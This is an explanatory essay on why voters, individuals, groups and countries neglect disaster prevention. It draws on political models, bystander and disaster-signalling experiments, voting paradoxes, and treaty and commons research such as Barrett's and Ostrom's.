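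California's flood bonds show how much timing can matter. In January 2005 experts called the Central Valley's weak levees a "ticking time bomb", but the state took no large-scale action until Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. The next year 64% of California voters approved $4.1 billion for flood protection, including majorities in Los Angeles and Orange counties, which most of the work wouldn't protect. Concern can also fade quickly. Healy and Malhotra cite polls from New Orleans, where 30% of residents named the levees and pumps among their top two rebuilding priorities in late 2006, but only 2% of voters named them as the top priority by mid-2008. The questions differ, so the true drop was probably smaller, though still large.

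There is also direct evidence that politicians misjudge their voters. Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) told people what their state spent on disasters and what disasters had cost it. On average, people wanted about six times as much spending on both preparedness and relief, but state legislators thought their constituents cared more about relief. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a policy brief on the research, adds that legislators respond to what they think voters want but remain more willing to pay for relief. People can say they want more spending without having to pay for it, so the mismatch in priorities is more informative than the sixfold figure.

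### Why rational voters might punish prevention

Voters could want prevention, notice it and still vote against the politician who provides it. *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which politicians know their own motives but voters don't. Voters in the model are fully rational and certain that incumbents spend too little on prevention, yet they re-elect nearly all of them and would vote against one who spent more.

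This can happen in a hypothetical town where everyone knows a large levee is needed. Four in five mayors are honest, but the fifth takes kickbacks from builders and gets more for a large levee. Voters can see the levee but not the kickbacks.

1. Suppose voters turn out any mayor who builds the large levee. An honest mayor who wants to stay in office will usually build a small one. So will many corrupt mayors, since a second term brings more chances to steal.
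2. A few mayors build the large levee anyway. Say 5% of honest mayors do so out of duty and 30% of corrupt ones do so for the money. Of 100 mayors, that makes 4 honest and 6 corrupt.
3. A voter who sees a large levee should therefore conclude that there is a 60% chance that her mayor is corrupt. An untried challenger has only a 20% chance of being corrupt. The levee is already built and will stay whoever wins, so she votes for the challenger.
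4. Among the 90 mayors who build small levees, 14 are corrupt, or about 16%. That is slightly better than the challenger's 20%, so voters keep them.

The suspicion in step 1 is justified, and nobody can do better by acting differently alone. Ninety per cent of mayors win re-election, and ninety per cent of towns have a levee that everyone knows is too small. Making a single voter more patient or better informed about floods wouldn't help, because she already knows the levee is too small. A way to see where the money went, such as an independent audit of the contracts, would help.

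Bonfiglioli and Gancia, in *Uncertainty, Electoral Incentives and Political Myopia*, reach a similar result in a model without corruption. Voters in the model can't observe policy choices and try to judge the incumbent's ability. A politician can therefore look more competent today by skimping on investments that bring later benefits. Greater uncertainty reduces this problem, presumably because voters then infer less from this year's results.

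The evidence on distrust is mixed. UConn Today's *When it Comes to Disaster Prevention Policies, Who Can We Trust?* describes research in which people were less willing to pay for prevention when policymakers seemed to benefit from it. Gagliarducci, Paserman and Patacchini (2019), in *Hurricanes, Climate Change Policies and Electoral Accountability*, found that some members of Congress, mostly those in safe seats, took up climate legislation after hurricanes and then did worse at the next election. But climate policy is unusually partisan, so voters may have objected to the policy itself rather than distrusted the motive. Respondents to the survey by Gilens and colleagues didn't find the risk of corruption an especially good reason to prefer relief, and they rewarded the imaginary governor although nobody had vouched for his honesty. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention,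 No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Nicholas Short, one of the survey's designers, told officials that a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, both parties support it and officials explain the need for it. However, voters often can't tell whether spending is wasteful, as in the invented town.

### Who organises

Politicians also hear from people between elections, and more from some than from others. The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that a small group whose members each have a lot at stake will organise more easily than a large group whose members each have a little at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost ten firms $10 million each and benefit 10 million people by $20 each, for a total of $100 million in costs and $200 million in benefits. A single firm could sensibly spend $1 million fighting the rule, even if the other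 nine gave nothing, as long as this raised the chance of defeating it by more than 10 percentage points. The citizens together have twice as much at stake as the firms, but they would struggle to organise because none would give up a day's work to defend $20 and each could free ride on the others' efforts.

US flood insurance followed this pattern. The federal government insures houses in flood zones, and for decades it charged many owners of older houses far less than their risk warranted. This exposed taxpayers to the shortfall and gave the owners less reason to raise their houses or move. In 2012 Congress passed the Biggert-Waters Act, which phased out many of the discounts. Some owners faced bills thousands of dollars higher, and they organised against the law alongside estate agents and home builders. In March 2014 Congress passed a second law that slowed or cancelled many of the increases.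 To recover part of the money, it added a yearly charge to every policy, but the charge was only $25 for a family's main home, an amount hardly anyone would organise against.

The owners had a reasonable complaint, since many had bought their homes expecting the old rates. Olson's argument can hold even when the organised side is right, because it requires only that legislators hear more clearly about that side's losses than about everyone else's gains. Organised interests also sometimes support protection, as the chemical industry did with the ozone treaty. Still, the argument helps explain the preference for relief over prevention. People whose houses have just flooded know who they are and can call their representative together, but some of the people a levee will save in fifteen years haven't been born, and the rest don't yet know that it will save them.

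### Telling the explanations apart

Low spending on prevention is consistent with all of these explanations, so more budget figures won't distinguish between them, but two experiments could help. Researchers could tell voters in randomly chosen districts what their incumbent had spent on prevention, then measure the effect on actual votes. They could also show randomly chosen legislators what their own voters want, then track those legislators' budgets.

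| If the main cause is that… | Voters who learn of the spending would… | Legislators who learn what voters want would… |
|---|---|---|
| voters don't want prevention | ignore it | spend no more |
| voters don't notice prevention | reward it | spend more only if they can publicise it |
| politicians misread voters | reward it | spend more |
| voters distrust the spender | punish it, unless an audit vouches for it | spend no more |
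| organised groups outweigh voters | reward it | spend more only where no such group loses |

The nearest thing to an experiment on voters is Project Impact, a late-1990s programme that gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters and involved local businesses and residents in the work. Healy and Malhotra found that between 1996 and 2000 the vote shifted 1.9 percentage points more towards the Democrats, who then held the presidency, in participating counties than elsewhere. This suggests that voters reward prevention they can see, but the government chose the communities, which may have differed from others in ways that also affected the vote. Gilens and colleagues cite a randomised experiment on local politicians. Those told that a newspaper had covered an infrastructure failure that caused flooding became more willing to support repairs that required a large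 tax increase. This is consistent with politicians neglecting prevention because they expect nobody to notice, though the experiment measured what they said they would support rather than what they spent.

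## Are individuals better than groups at handling danger?

Blaming distrustful voters or mistaken politicians means assuming that people would take sensible care if they were deciding alone. Homeowners who buy fire insurance are weak evidence for this, because mortgage lenders usually require it and the owners may have had little choice. Flood insurance is a better test, since standard American home policies don't cover floods and many owners are free to go without it.

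### Dry years and large numbers

Researchers at RAND estimated in 2006 that only about half of single-family homes in America's officially mapped high-risk flood zones had flood insurance, although many lenders have to require it there. Outside those zones, about 1% had it. Michel-Kerjan, Lemoyne de Forges and Kunreuther (2012) tracked federal flood policies from 2001 to 2009 and found that the typical owner kept a policy for only two to four years. Some owners have good reasons to go without insurance, such as more urgent bills or the expectation of disaster relief. But the federal government discounts many policies, so price can't be the whole explanation.

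In *The Ostrich Paradox* (2017), Robert Meyer and Howard Kunreuther of the Wharton School blame six biases for people's failure to prepare for disasters. People focus on the near future, forget past disasters, expect to be spared, stick with what they already do, attend to only part of the information and copy their neighbours. A homeowner who hears of a 1% annual chance of a flood may treat it as zero, so Meyer and Kunreuther suggest telling her that the chance over 25 years is more than one in five. Their list works better as a checklist than as a theory, since six biases can explain almost any failure to prepare. Copying the neighbours also leads people to buy insurance when everyone on their street has it.

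Experience can mislead even people who pay attention to it. Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004) offered students a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Some read a description of the two options. Others learned about them by pressing buttons that showed sample results, as often as they liked, before making their actual choice. The certain loss was slightly better on average, and 64% of those who read the description chose it, compared with 28% of those who sampled. Students typically pressed about 15 times in all, and someone who tries the risky button seven times has a 48% chance of never seeing the large loss (0.9⁷). People often give too much weight to rare events they have read about, which may be why they buy lottery tickets, but they tend to neglect dangers they know mainly from uneventful years.

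People may also neglect a rare disaster even when it would be very large. Wiener's remark that people go numb at the number of deaths draws on work by the psychologist Paul Slovic. In a 1997 experiment by Slovic, Fetherstonhaugh and others, participants said how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000, as if each life counted for less when more people were at risk. But some participants may have taken a low share of lives saved as a sign of poor work. The evidence is weaker for a more famous finding, that people give more to one named child than to a cause described in statistics. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023) repeated the best-known experiment with about a thousand people and found no such effect.

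So the first premise of the pessimistic argument, that individuals pursue their goals competently, doesn't hold well for rare dangers. The lender's rule suggests that institutions sometimes protect people from their own neglect. But groups might still handle these dangers worse than individuals do.

### The smoke-filled room

In 1968 the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley asked students to fill in a questionnaire, then piped white smoke into the room through a vent. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. Another ten students each sat with two actors who ignored it, and only one of the ten reported it. Latané and Darley also tested eight groups of three real students. If each student had been as likely to report the smoke as a student sitting alone, somebody would have reported it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³), but somebody did in only three of the eight. The samples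 are small, but the gap between 75% and 10% is too large to be explained by chance.

The usual explanation is pluralistic ignorance, in which people privately worry but conclude that there is no danger because others look calm. Suppose a student thinks there is a 30% chance of a fire, and that people are half as likely to sit calmly if there is one. Seeing two calm neighbours should then lower her estimate to about 10%. Her reasoning is sound, but her neighbours may look calm only because they are waiting to see how she reacts, in which case their calm is not evidence of safety.

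Embarrassment could produce the same scene, since a student might believe the room was on fire but stay put for fear of looking silly. Katja Grace (2021), in an essay on whether there will ever be a "fire alarm" for AI, finds this plausible but notes that Latané and Darley preferred the explanation that people beside relaxed companions fail to see the smoke as dangerous. The remedy depends on the cause, because people who have misread one another need to learn what the others privately think, while embarrassed people need someone else to stand up first. Grace doubts that either problem leads to complete paralysis. She expects concern to build, but more slowly than it should, as evidence accumulates and a few people risk looking foolish.

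People hold back even when they can't see one another. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968), students overheard what sounded like an epileptic seizure. All those who thought they alone had heard it went for help, compared with 62% of those who believed four others were listening. Because the students couldn't see one another, other people's calm faces could not have misled them. Darley and Latané concluded that each student felt less responsible when others could act, which is close to free riding.

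Later work supports the smoke experiment but suggests that the effect of company depends on how companions react and how serious the danger is. Kinateder and Warren (2016) set off a fire alarm while people worked on a task, in a real laboratory and in a virtual copy of it. Compared with people who were alone, participants were less likely to leave if a companion ignored the alarm and more likely to leave if the companion left. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) combined 105 results from over 7,700 people and found that company made people moderately less likely to help. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, perhaps because they are harder to mistake for something harmless. The Psychologist describes an experiment in which 86 people thought they were watching strangers flirt over a live video link. Its lesson was that people are likely to help if they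 can see that someone is in serious danger.

Philpot and colleagues (2020) studied security-camera footage of 219 public conflicts in three countries and found that at least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten. Intervention was more likely when more people were present. Even if each person in a crowd is less likely to help than a person alone, the victim may still be safer in the crowd because there are more potential helpers. Groups did not have this advantage in the smoke-filled room experiment, where a group of three was less likely to raise the alarm than one student.

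### Reassurance travels faster

People in a real emergency can also pass messages, which might spread true warnings or false comfort. *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments* (Shirado, Crawford and Christakis, 2020) tested this with 2,480 people in 108 online groups. Each player started with $2. A disaster might strike at any moment and take everything from those still in the game, but a player could leave at any time for $1. Players who avoided disaster also earned 10 cents for every other player who had chosen correctly, so they had a reason to pass on good information.

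One player in each group knew from the start whether a disaster was coming. Players could communicate only by pressing a "Safe" or "Danger" button, which changed the colour of their spot on four neighbours' screens for five seconds. In half the groups, a disaster struck after 75 seconds. Another 168 people played without contact, and 57.2% of those who had not been told whether a disaster was coming stayed to the end.

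When no disaster was coming, connected players were more likely than isolated ones to make the right choice and stay. But they were also generally less likely to leave when a disaster was coming. The best networks, which were small and tightly knit, only did as well as isolated players, even though every group included someone who knew whether a disaster was coming.

Players who had heard nothing tended to press "Safe". Some people in classroom versions of the game explained that they took hearing nothing as a good sign. In groups of 20 heading for disaster, about 40% of players were showing a safe signal within ten seconds. Each safe signal from a neighbour cut a player's rate of leaving by about 40%. A single warning had more influence than a single reassurance, but reassurances were far more common and spread faster, whether or not they were true. Informed players often paused between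 warnings to make sure others were listening, and their neighbours sometimes mistook the pause for doubt. In further sessions, Shirado and colleagues let people keep signalling after they had left, or let neighbours see them leave, but connected players were still less likely overall to leave than people deciding alone.

Shirado and colleagues describe staying as economically irrational, given a 50% chance of disaster. But they told the players only that a disaster "may or may not strike". If eight other players would escape a disaster, leaving is the better bet only for a player who thinks the chance of disaster is above about 36%, so an optimist who stayed wasn't necessarily irrational.

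In groups of 20 facing a disaster, players earned an average of $0.47, but each would have earned $2.90 if everyone had left. Shirado and colleagues attribute the $2.43 difference to miscommunication. Most of it would have occurred without any communication, though, because players would still have averaged only about $0.75 if they had left as often as isolated players did.

Across all games, players in networks of 20 chose correctly 55% or 63% of the time, depending on the network's layout, compared with 52% for isolated players. Contact made people calmer, which protected them from false alarms but left them exposed to real danger. That tradeoff could be worthwhile where alarms are frequent and losses are small, but not where the danger is catastrophic.

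Groups can also learn whom to trust. In *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* (Shirado, 2022), people played a similar game four times, and the same player in each group had the inside knowledge every time. Some groups could change whom they followed after seeing how others had done in the last round. By the fourth round, 76.7% of players in these groups chose correctly, compared with 67.1% in fixed networks and 59.1% of people playing alone. In games with a disaster, only about a fifth of players left in time in the first round. By the fourth, that share had risen by 47 percentage points in the groups that could change whom they followed and by 22 points among people playing alone. This kind of learning requires repeated experience, so a town that floods every decade can learn which forecasters to believe, but a civilization facing its first engineered pandemic has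 to rely on whatever trust it has already built.

### Cleverer and less generous

Groups clearly do better than individuals in many other laboratory tasks. In *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, Charness and Sutter (2012) reviewed experiments by economists and concluded that groups come closer to the choices game theory predicts and are less affected by biases, limited reasoning and social feelings.

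*Are Groups More Rational than Individuals* (Conversable Economist, 2012), by the editor of the journal that published the review, describes some of the games. In one, every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to half the average. If the others choose at random, their average will be about 50, so 25 is a good guess. If they all work this out, 12 or 13 is better, and a player who follows the reasoning to its end picks 0. Groups pick lower numbers than individuals. In another test, participants read about Linda, an outspoken woman who campaigned for social justice as a student, and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, yet 85% of individuals chose it in early research. Pairs and groups of three made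 the mistake less often.

This skill doesn't clearly carry over to risk. Charness and Sutter's *Suggested further reading*, the list that accompanies the review, covers lottery experiments in which groups were more cautious than individuals, less cautious, or no different. But groups weren't slower in two experiments, one of them about steering an imaginary economy. They gathered no more information than individuals did before deciding.

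Better reasoning about self-interest can leave everybody poorer. Suppose one player has $10 and can pass any of it to another, and the experimenter triples whatever she passes. If she passes it all, the other player has $30 and could return half, leaving each with $15. But a selfish player would return nothing, and someone who expects this will pass nothing. Groups tend to pass less than individuals and to return less. In another game, one side proposes how to split a sum, and both sides get nothing if the other refuses. Groups of three demanded about 10 percentage points more for themselves than individuals did. How group members talk to one another can change this. In a game about wages and effort, groups whose members typed messages to one another offered lower wages and less effort than individuals did, while groups that met face to face offered wages similar to those of individuals and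 put in more effort.

*Are Groups more Rational than Individuals* (Kugler, Kausel and Kocher, 2012) reviewed 25 years of research and found that groups tend to be more rationally selfish than individuals. The research included the prisoner's dilemma, a collective action problem in which each of two sides gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Wildschut and colleagues (2003) found from 130 comparisons that groups in such situations are also more competitive with each other than individuals are. Members may expect the other group to cheat, and they can tell themselves that they are being loyal rather than greedy. A delegation of ministers may therefore understand a treaty better than any one of them would, but be less willing to trust the other delegation.

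Anita Woolley and colleagues proposed in 2010 that groups have a collective intelligence, much as people have a general intelligence, so that a group that does well at one kind of task tends to do well at others. In *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yang and Sandberg (2023) argue that improving collective intelligence would help against many catastrophes at once. They report that a single factor explains 43% of the variation in how groups perform across tasks as different as brainstorming and negotiation. Taking turns to speak and noticing other people's cues seem to matter more to a group's performance than its members' own intelligence.

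Critics dispute both findings. Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed the data and found little support for a single factor. Bates and Gupta (2017) found that members' IQs explained most of the difference between good and bad groups. In any case, a factor that ranks groups against one another can't show that groups do better than individuals. Yang and Sandberg are more persuasive about committed minorities, small numbers of people who hold to a view whatever others think. They cite an experiment in which such a minority could change a group's conventions once it made up about a quarter of the members. The informed players in the disaster game made up between 1.5% and 10% of their groups, which may help explain why they had so little effect, although changing a convention is easier than getting people to flee.

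### Counting votes

Even people who never speak to one another can do better together than apart. Suppose three officials each judge correctly 60% of the time whether a levee will hold, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right, or if exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 64.8%

If 101 officials judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, adding voters makes the majority less accurate, and a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time. But if officials who are right 60% of the time all repeat the reading of the same faulty gauge, they are right or wrong together, and the majority is right 60% of the time however many there are. The rush of safe signals in the disaster game was a shared error of this sort, since players copied one another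 before most of them knew anything.

A majority vote also gives equal weight to a missed disaster and a false alarm. Three watchmen might each notice 60% of real fires and mistakenly see a fire on 20% of quiet nights. If two must agree before ringing the bell, they catch 65% of fires and wake the town on 10% of quiet nights. If any one of them can ring it, they catch 94% but wake the town on 49%. Any of the students in the smoke-filled room could have reported the smoke alone, but they behaved as though they needed one another's agreement.

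Groups decide more accurately by discussion than by majority vote, though perhaps not by much. *Group decision making* (Collins) describes a 1938 experiment in which Thorndike had people answer questions alone and then in groups. When most members had the right answer beforehand, the group chose it 79% of the time. When most were wrong, the group still reached the right answer 44% of the time, which a majority vote could not have done. Overall, discussion was right 66% of the time and majority voting 62%. The gain may be small partly because members mostly discuss what they all already know. Jarrett (2009) reports this pattern across 72 studies of 4,795 groups, although groups did better when members shared what only they knew.

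A group can fail even when every member reasons perfectly. Suppose three ministers are deciding whether to pay for a vaccine stockpile, and all agree to do so only if the threat is real and the stockpile would work.

| | Is the threat real? | Does the measure work? | Should we act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minister A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Minister B | Yes | No | No |
| Minister C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 1–2 |

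A cabinet can declare that a threat is real and that a measure works, yet refuse to act, even though each minister's own answers are consistent. An observer who blames cowardice or stupidity may therefore be wrong. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can always prevent it if the rule allows members any consistent set of opinions, treats all members alike, and settles every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone.

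The cabinet can vote on the two reasons and let the decision follow, or vote directly on whether to act. Suppose the threat is real, the measure works, and each minister independently has a 60% chance of being right about each question. Voting on the reasons then leads to action 42% of the time (0.648²), compared with 30% when voting on the action. If the threat is real but the measure doesn't work, the cabinet wrongly pays for it 23% of the time when it votes on the reasons and 15% when it votes on the action. Voting on the reasons therefore suits cases where missing a real danger would do far more harm than buying an unnecessary stockpile.

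### Which decisions suit whom

Whether individuals or groups perform better may depend on the task. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Do Teams Outperform Individuals* describes research in which 1,231 people did 20 tasks, either alone or in groups of three or six. The advantage of working together varied enormously from task to task.

Groups tend to do better than individuals when one member can show the others why an answer is right, as in the Linda the bank teller problem. But the members need to be able to talk. *Effort and Performance* found that people who shared a reward but couldn't communicate made less effort, whereas groups that could talk did as well as their best member would have done alone. In *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, Stafford describes groups estimating unfamiliar quantities. Those that agreed on a method and worked through its parts were more accurate than those that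 haggled over each member's first guess.

Individuals do better than groups when the first sign of danger is ambiguous and everyone in a group would wait for somebody else to react. They are also better placed to begin an exchange that depends on trust. Groups learn better from experience while conditions stay the same. In *Decisions from Experience*, groups outperformed individuals until conditions changed, then lost their advantage, apparently because they behaved as if they remembered the old conditions too well.

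A new kind of catastrophe is hard for both individuals and groups, because an individual has only uneventful years to learn from and a group has no record of who was right last time. One person put in charge of such decisions would be as prone to neglect the danger as any homeowner. A better response is for group members to write down their own estimates before they hear anyone else's, so that a worried minority can find out how large it is. Where an investigation takes little time or money, a single member's warning should be enough to start one.

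## Why do countries that would all gain from prevention fail to agree?

A government can order its own ministries to buy a vaccine stockpile, but it can't order another country to buy one. States can stay out of treaties, and they can usually leave the ones they have joined. The economist Scott Barrett therefore studied self-enforcing agreements, which are treaties that each member prefers to keep even though no higher authority compels it to. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he concluded that such treaties achieve little when many countries share a problem and have a lot to gain from solving it.

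### Four members out of a hundred

In a simple model, a hundred identical countries face a common danger. Each can make an effort that lowers its own welfare by 3.5 units and raises every country's, including its own, by 1. A country that acts alone loses 2.5 units, so none acts. If all of them act, each gains 100 units and gives up 3.5, which leaves it 96.5 units better off.

Barrett (2016), in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*, models a treaty in three stages. Countries decide whether to join, the members then decide together whether to act, and finally the outsiders decide for themselves. Outsiders never act, because acting always costs them 2.5 more than it brings them. The size of the treaty follows from what each possible group of members would do:

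1. Three members wouldn't act, since each would receive 3 and pay 3.5.
2. Four members would act, since each would receive 4, pay 3.5 and gain 0.5.
3. None of the four would leave. The other three would then stop acting, and the deserter's gain would fall from 0.5 to nothing.
4. No fifth country would join. Outside the treaty it receives 4 for free, while inside it would receive 5, pay 3.5 and keep only 1.5.

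Larger treaties are unstable for the same reason. With sixty members, each would gain 56.5, but a member that left would gain 59 from the others' efforts while making none itself. The stable treaty of four brings the world a total gain of 386, 4% of the 9,650 that full cooperation would bring.

The sixty could try to prevent desertion by agreeing that the treaty lapses if anyone leaves. A country that believed this would stay, because it would lose 56.5 by leaving. But to carry out the threat, the other 59 would each have to give up 55.5 to punish one deserter. Barrett assumes that they would keep the treaty going instead, and a country that expects this leaves. Much of the pessimism depends on this assumption. Governments do sometimes accept losses to punish a cheat, though probably not losses that large. In the treaty of four, the threat is credible because the three remaining members would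 have no reason to continue.

In this model, large treaties can be stable only when they achieve little. If the effort costs 98.5 instead of 3.5, acting becomes worthwhile only with 99 members, and each of them gains 0.5. Even full cooperation would bring only 1.5 per country.

Real environmental treaties often have far more than four members. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024), a survey of the theory, explains that at most three countries join under common assumptions about costs and benefits, but that a treaty can attract more if it requires less of them. Wide membership may therefore be a sign that a treaty requires little.

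Harstad also describes how treaties can attract more countries and be more useful. A country that has built wind farms can cut its emissions cheaply, so the others will demand deeper cuts from it in the next negotiation. Expecting this, countries build less before they negotiate, and frequent short treaties can leave everyone worse off than no treaty. But if a small group would sign only a short treaty while it waited for others to join, a country tempted to free ride has more reason to join at the start, because it can expect a poor result from staying out. Harstad's models leave out altruism and reciprocity, which he thinks are harder to observe in international policymaking than in daily life.

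### When countries know how much is enough

In the example so far, each effort does the same amount of good. Some dangers instead have a threshold, a level of total effort below which a catastrophe occurs or becomes likely. Suppose each of the hundred countries will lose 50 unless all of them act. A country will now act if it expects the other 99 to, because by giving up 3.5 it gains 1 and avoids losing 50, but it will still do nothing if it expects the others to do nothing. Either situation can last, and every country prefers the one in which they all act. They need to coordinate, like drivers choosing which side of the road to use, and no country gains by cheating once the others have agreed.

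In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008), Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues tested whether people can cooperate to prevent a shared loss. They gave each of six students €40. In each of ten rounds, every student paid €0, €2 or €4 into a common account without talking to the others. If the account reached €120, an equal share of which was €20 each, everyone kept what they had left. If it didn't, everyone risked losing all their remaining money.

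| Chance of loss if the group falls short | Each keeps if all pay €20 | Each keeps on average if nobody pays | Groups that reached €120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Missing the target was a financial mistake only at the highest risk. At a 10% risk the students did better by keeping their money, and at 50% they had no financial reason to prefer either course. At 90% they could expect to keep five times as much by meeting the target as by paying nothing, yet half the groups still failed. Several came close, and a student who had paid €18 into an account that fell just short could expect to keep only €2.20, less than if nobody had paid.

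Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, attributes the failure to the ban on talking. He shows that a treaty among the six would hold at a 90% risk. If all sign, each pays €20 and keeps €20. Suppose one withdraws. He can expect to keep only €4 if the group misses the target, so he would pay up to €36 to reach it. Knowing this, the other five pay €84 between them and leave the last €36 to him. They each keep €23.20, and he keeps €4. He would keep €20 under the treaty, so he stays in. The remaining members gain by punishing a deserter, whereas the 59 countries in the earlier example could punish one only by hurting themselves.

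Some experimental evidence supports Barrett's view. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a similar game in which groups did better when players could tell one another how they felt and what they expected. The messages had no effect on determined free riders, but they helped the more generous players keep paying after the group fell behind.

### When nobody knows how much is enough

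A threshold helps much less if nobody knows where it is. Suppose the number of countries that must act is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 100. Each country that acts then lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. A country would lose 50 in a catastrophe, so this reduction is worth 0.5 to it. Adding the original benefit of 1 brings its gain from acting to 1.5, but acting costs it 3.5, so it would rather free ride, even though the danger has raised the value of its effort to the world to 150. The stable treaty also shrinks from four members to three, because three countries acting together each gain 4.5, which already exceeds the cost.

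Less uncertainty would restore the incentive. If everyone knew that the number was between 91 and 100, the hundredth country to act would lower the risk by ten points, which is worth 5 to it. Roughly, countries can rely on one another as long as

range of possible thresholds ≤ loss from catastrophe / (cost of effort − own benefit from it)

which here is 50 / (3.5 − 1) = 20.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the idea on 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to twenty poker chips for the group, the first ten at 10 cents each and the rest at €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member. If the group bought fewer than a threshold number, each member lost about €15. The students first proposed a group target and made nonbinding pledges to buy a number of chips. When the threshold was known to be 150 chips, each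 student ended up with €32.50 if everyone bought fifteen and €16 if nobody bought any.

When the students knew the threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided catastrophe. The other two failed because one student in each bought far fewer chips than pledged. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made no significant difference. Another twenty groups knew only that the threshold was between 100 and 200 chips, and all of them suffered the catastrophe. For these students, an expensive chip cut the risk by one percentage point, which made it worth 20 cents to the buyer and €2 to the group. They proposed targets averaging about 166 chips, higher than those proposed by students who knew the threshold, but bought only about half that number.

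Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested narrower ranges in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. Their theory predicted that cooperation would fail once the range exceeded about 16 chips.

| Possible thresholds | Groups sure to avoid catastrophe | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
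| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The change occurs where predicted. The results for the narrowest and widest ranges match those of 2012 exactly, so the new evidence seems to come from the three in between. Cutting the range of possible thresholds from 100 chips to 30 made people more honest, but no group avoided catastrophe. Scientists would therefore have to locate a threshold quite precisely to change anyone's incentives.

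The experiments are less discouraging about gradual dangers. Purely selfish students would have bought no chips when the range was wide, yet the groups bought almost 80 on average. That was useless against a threshold of at least 100, but it would have been about half of what was needed against a danger that shrinks with every effort. The review *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* adds that people cooperate more when there is an uncertain threshold than when there is none. Real governments also negotiate for decades and can see what others have done, though watching one another may not be enough. In a later experiment with Dannenberg, which Barrett (2016) summarised in a lecture, reviewing everyone's pledges led groups to set higher targets and promise more, but not to contribute more.

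### Lone suppliers, weak links and races

One country can supply some public goods alone. If deflecting an asteroid costs 50 and saves one large country 80, that country will pay even if the other 99 contribute nothing. Two capable countries might each wait for the other, but neither would wait until impact. With such goods, the greater risk may be that someone acts against the wishes of the rest, for instance by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet.

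Other goods are provided only if every country does its part. A country that wipes out an infectious disease at home must keep vaccinating as long as travellers can bring it back. Suppose elimination costs each country 30, and once all have succeeded, each saves 100 by stopping vaccination. No country has a reason to free ride, because it would lose its own saving, but each will act only if it expects all the others to succeed. Barrett models smallpox eradication this way. If one country is too poor or too disrupted by war to finish the job, none of the others can stop vaccinating, so they have good reason to pay for its elimination effort.

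In a race, such as the one among Schelling's hockey players, each party gains by being ahead of the others. Suppose each of a hundred players gains 3 units of benefit from the extra success of going without a helmet, all of it taken from the other players, and loses 1 unit from the added danger. Each player is then 2 units better off without a helmet, whatever the others do. But if all hundred go without, their gains and losses in success cancel out, and the added danger leaves each of them 1 unit worse off than if they had all worn helmets.

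Four countries could gain by acting together in the first example, but four players who put on helmets would lose to the other 96. With these numbers, a helmet pact leaves its members better off only if at least 68 players sign it. However many sign, each is still tempted to break it, so members need a way to check that the others are complying. Checking is easy with helmets and much harder with secret weapons research or, perhaps, the training of an AI system. The National Hockey League solved this problem by making helmets compulsory for players who entered the league from 1979. It let existing players choose, and the last one without a helmet retired in 1997.

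No higher authority can impose rules on countries, but they can sometimes change their own incentives. For example, the ozone treaty restricted trade with countries that had not joined, so a country had more reason to join once its trading partners had.

### How villages avoid the tragedy

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that many communities had solved such problems without a government compelling them or private owners buying up the resource. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she compared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems, some of which their users had managed for centuries. Her cases included the Turkish fishers who drew lots for their spots and Törbel, a Swiss village that in 1517 forbade anyone to graze more cows on the shared mountain pasture than he could feed through the winter. Villagers could easily check by looking in a neighbour's barn, and the official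 who fined offenders kept half the money.

Ostrom identified eight conditions that the lasting arrangements tended to share. People know who may use the resource and what its boundaries are. The rules suit local circumstances, and the people who must follow them can help change them. Monitors are users themselves or answer to the users. Penalties start small and grow with repeated offences, and people can settle disputes quickly and cheaply. The government lets the users organise, and where the resource is large, small groups work within bigger ones. A 2010 review of 91 later studies by Michael Cox and colleagues found good support for these conditions.

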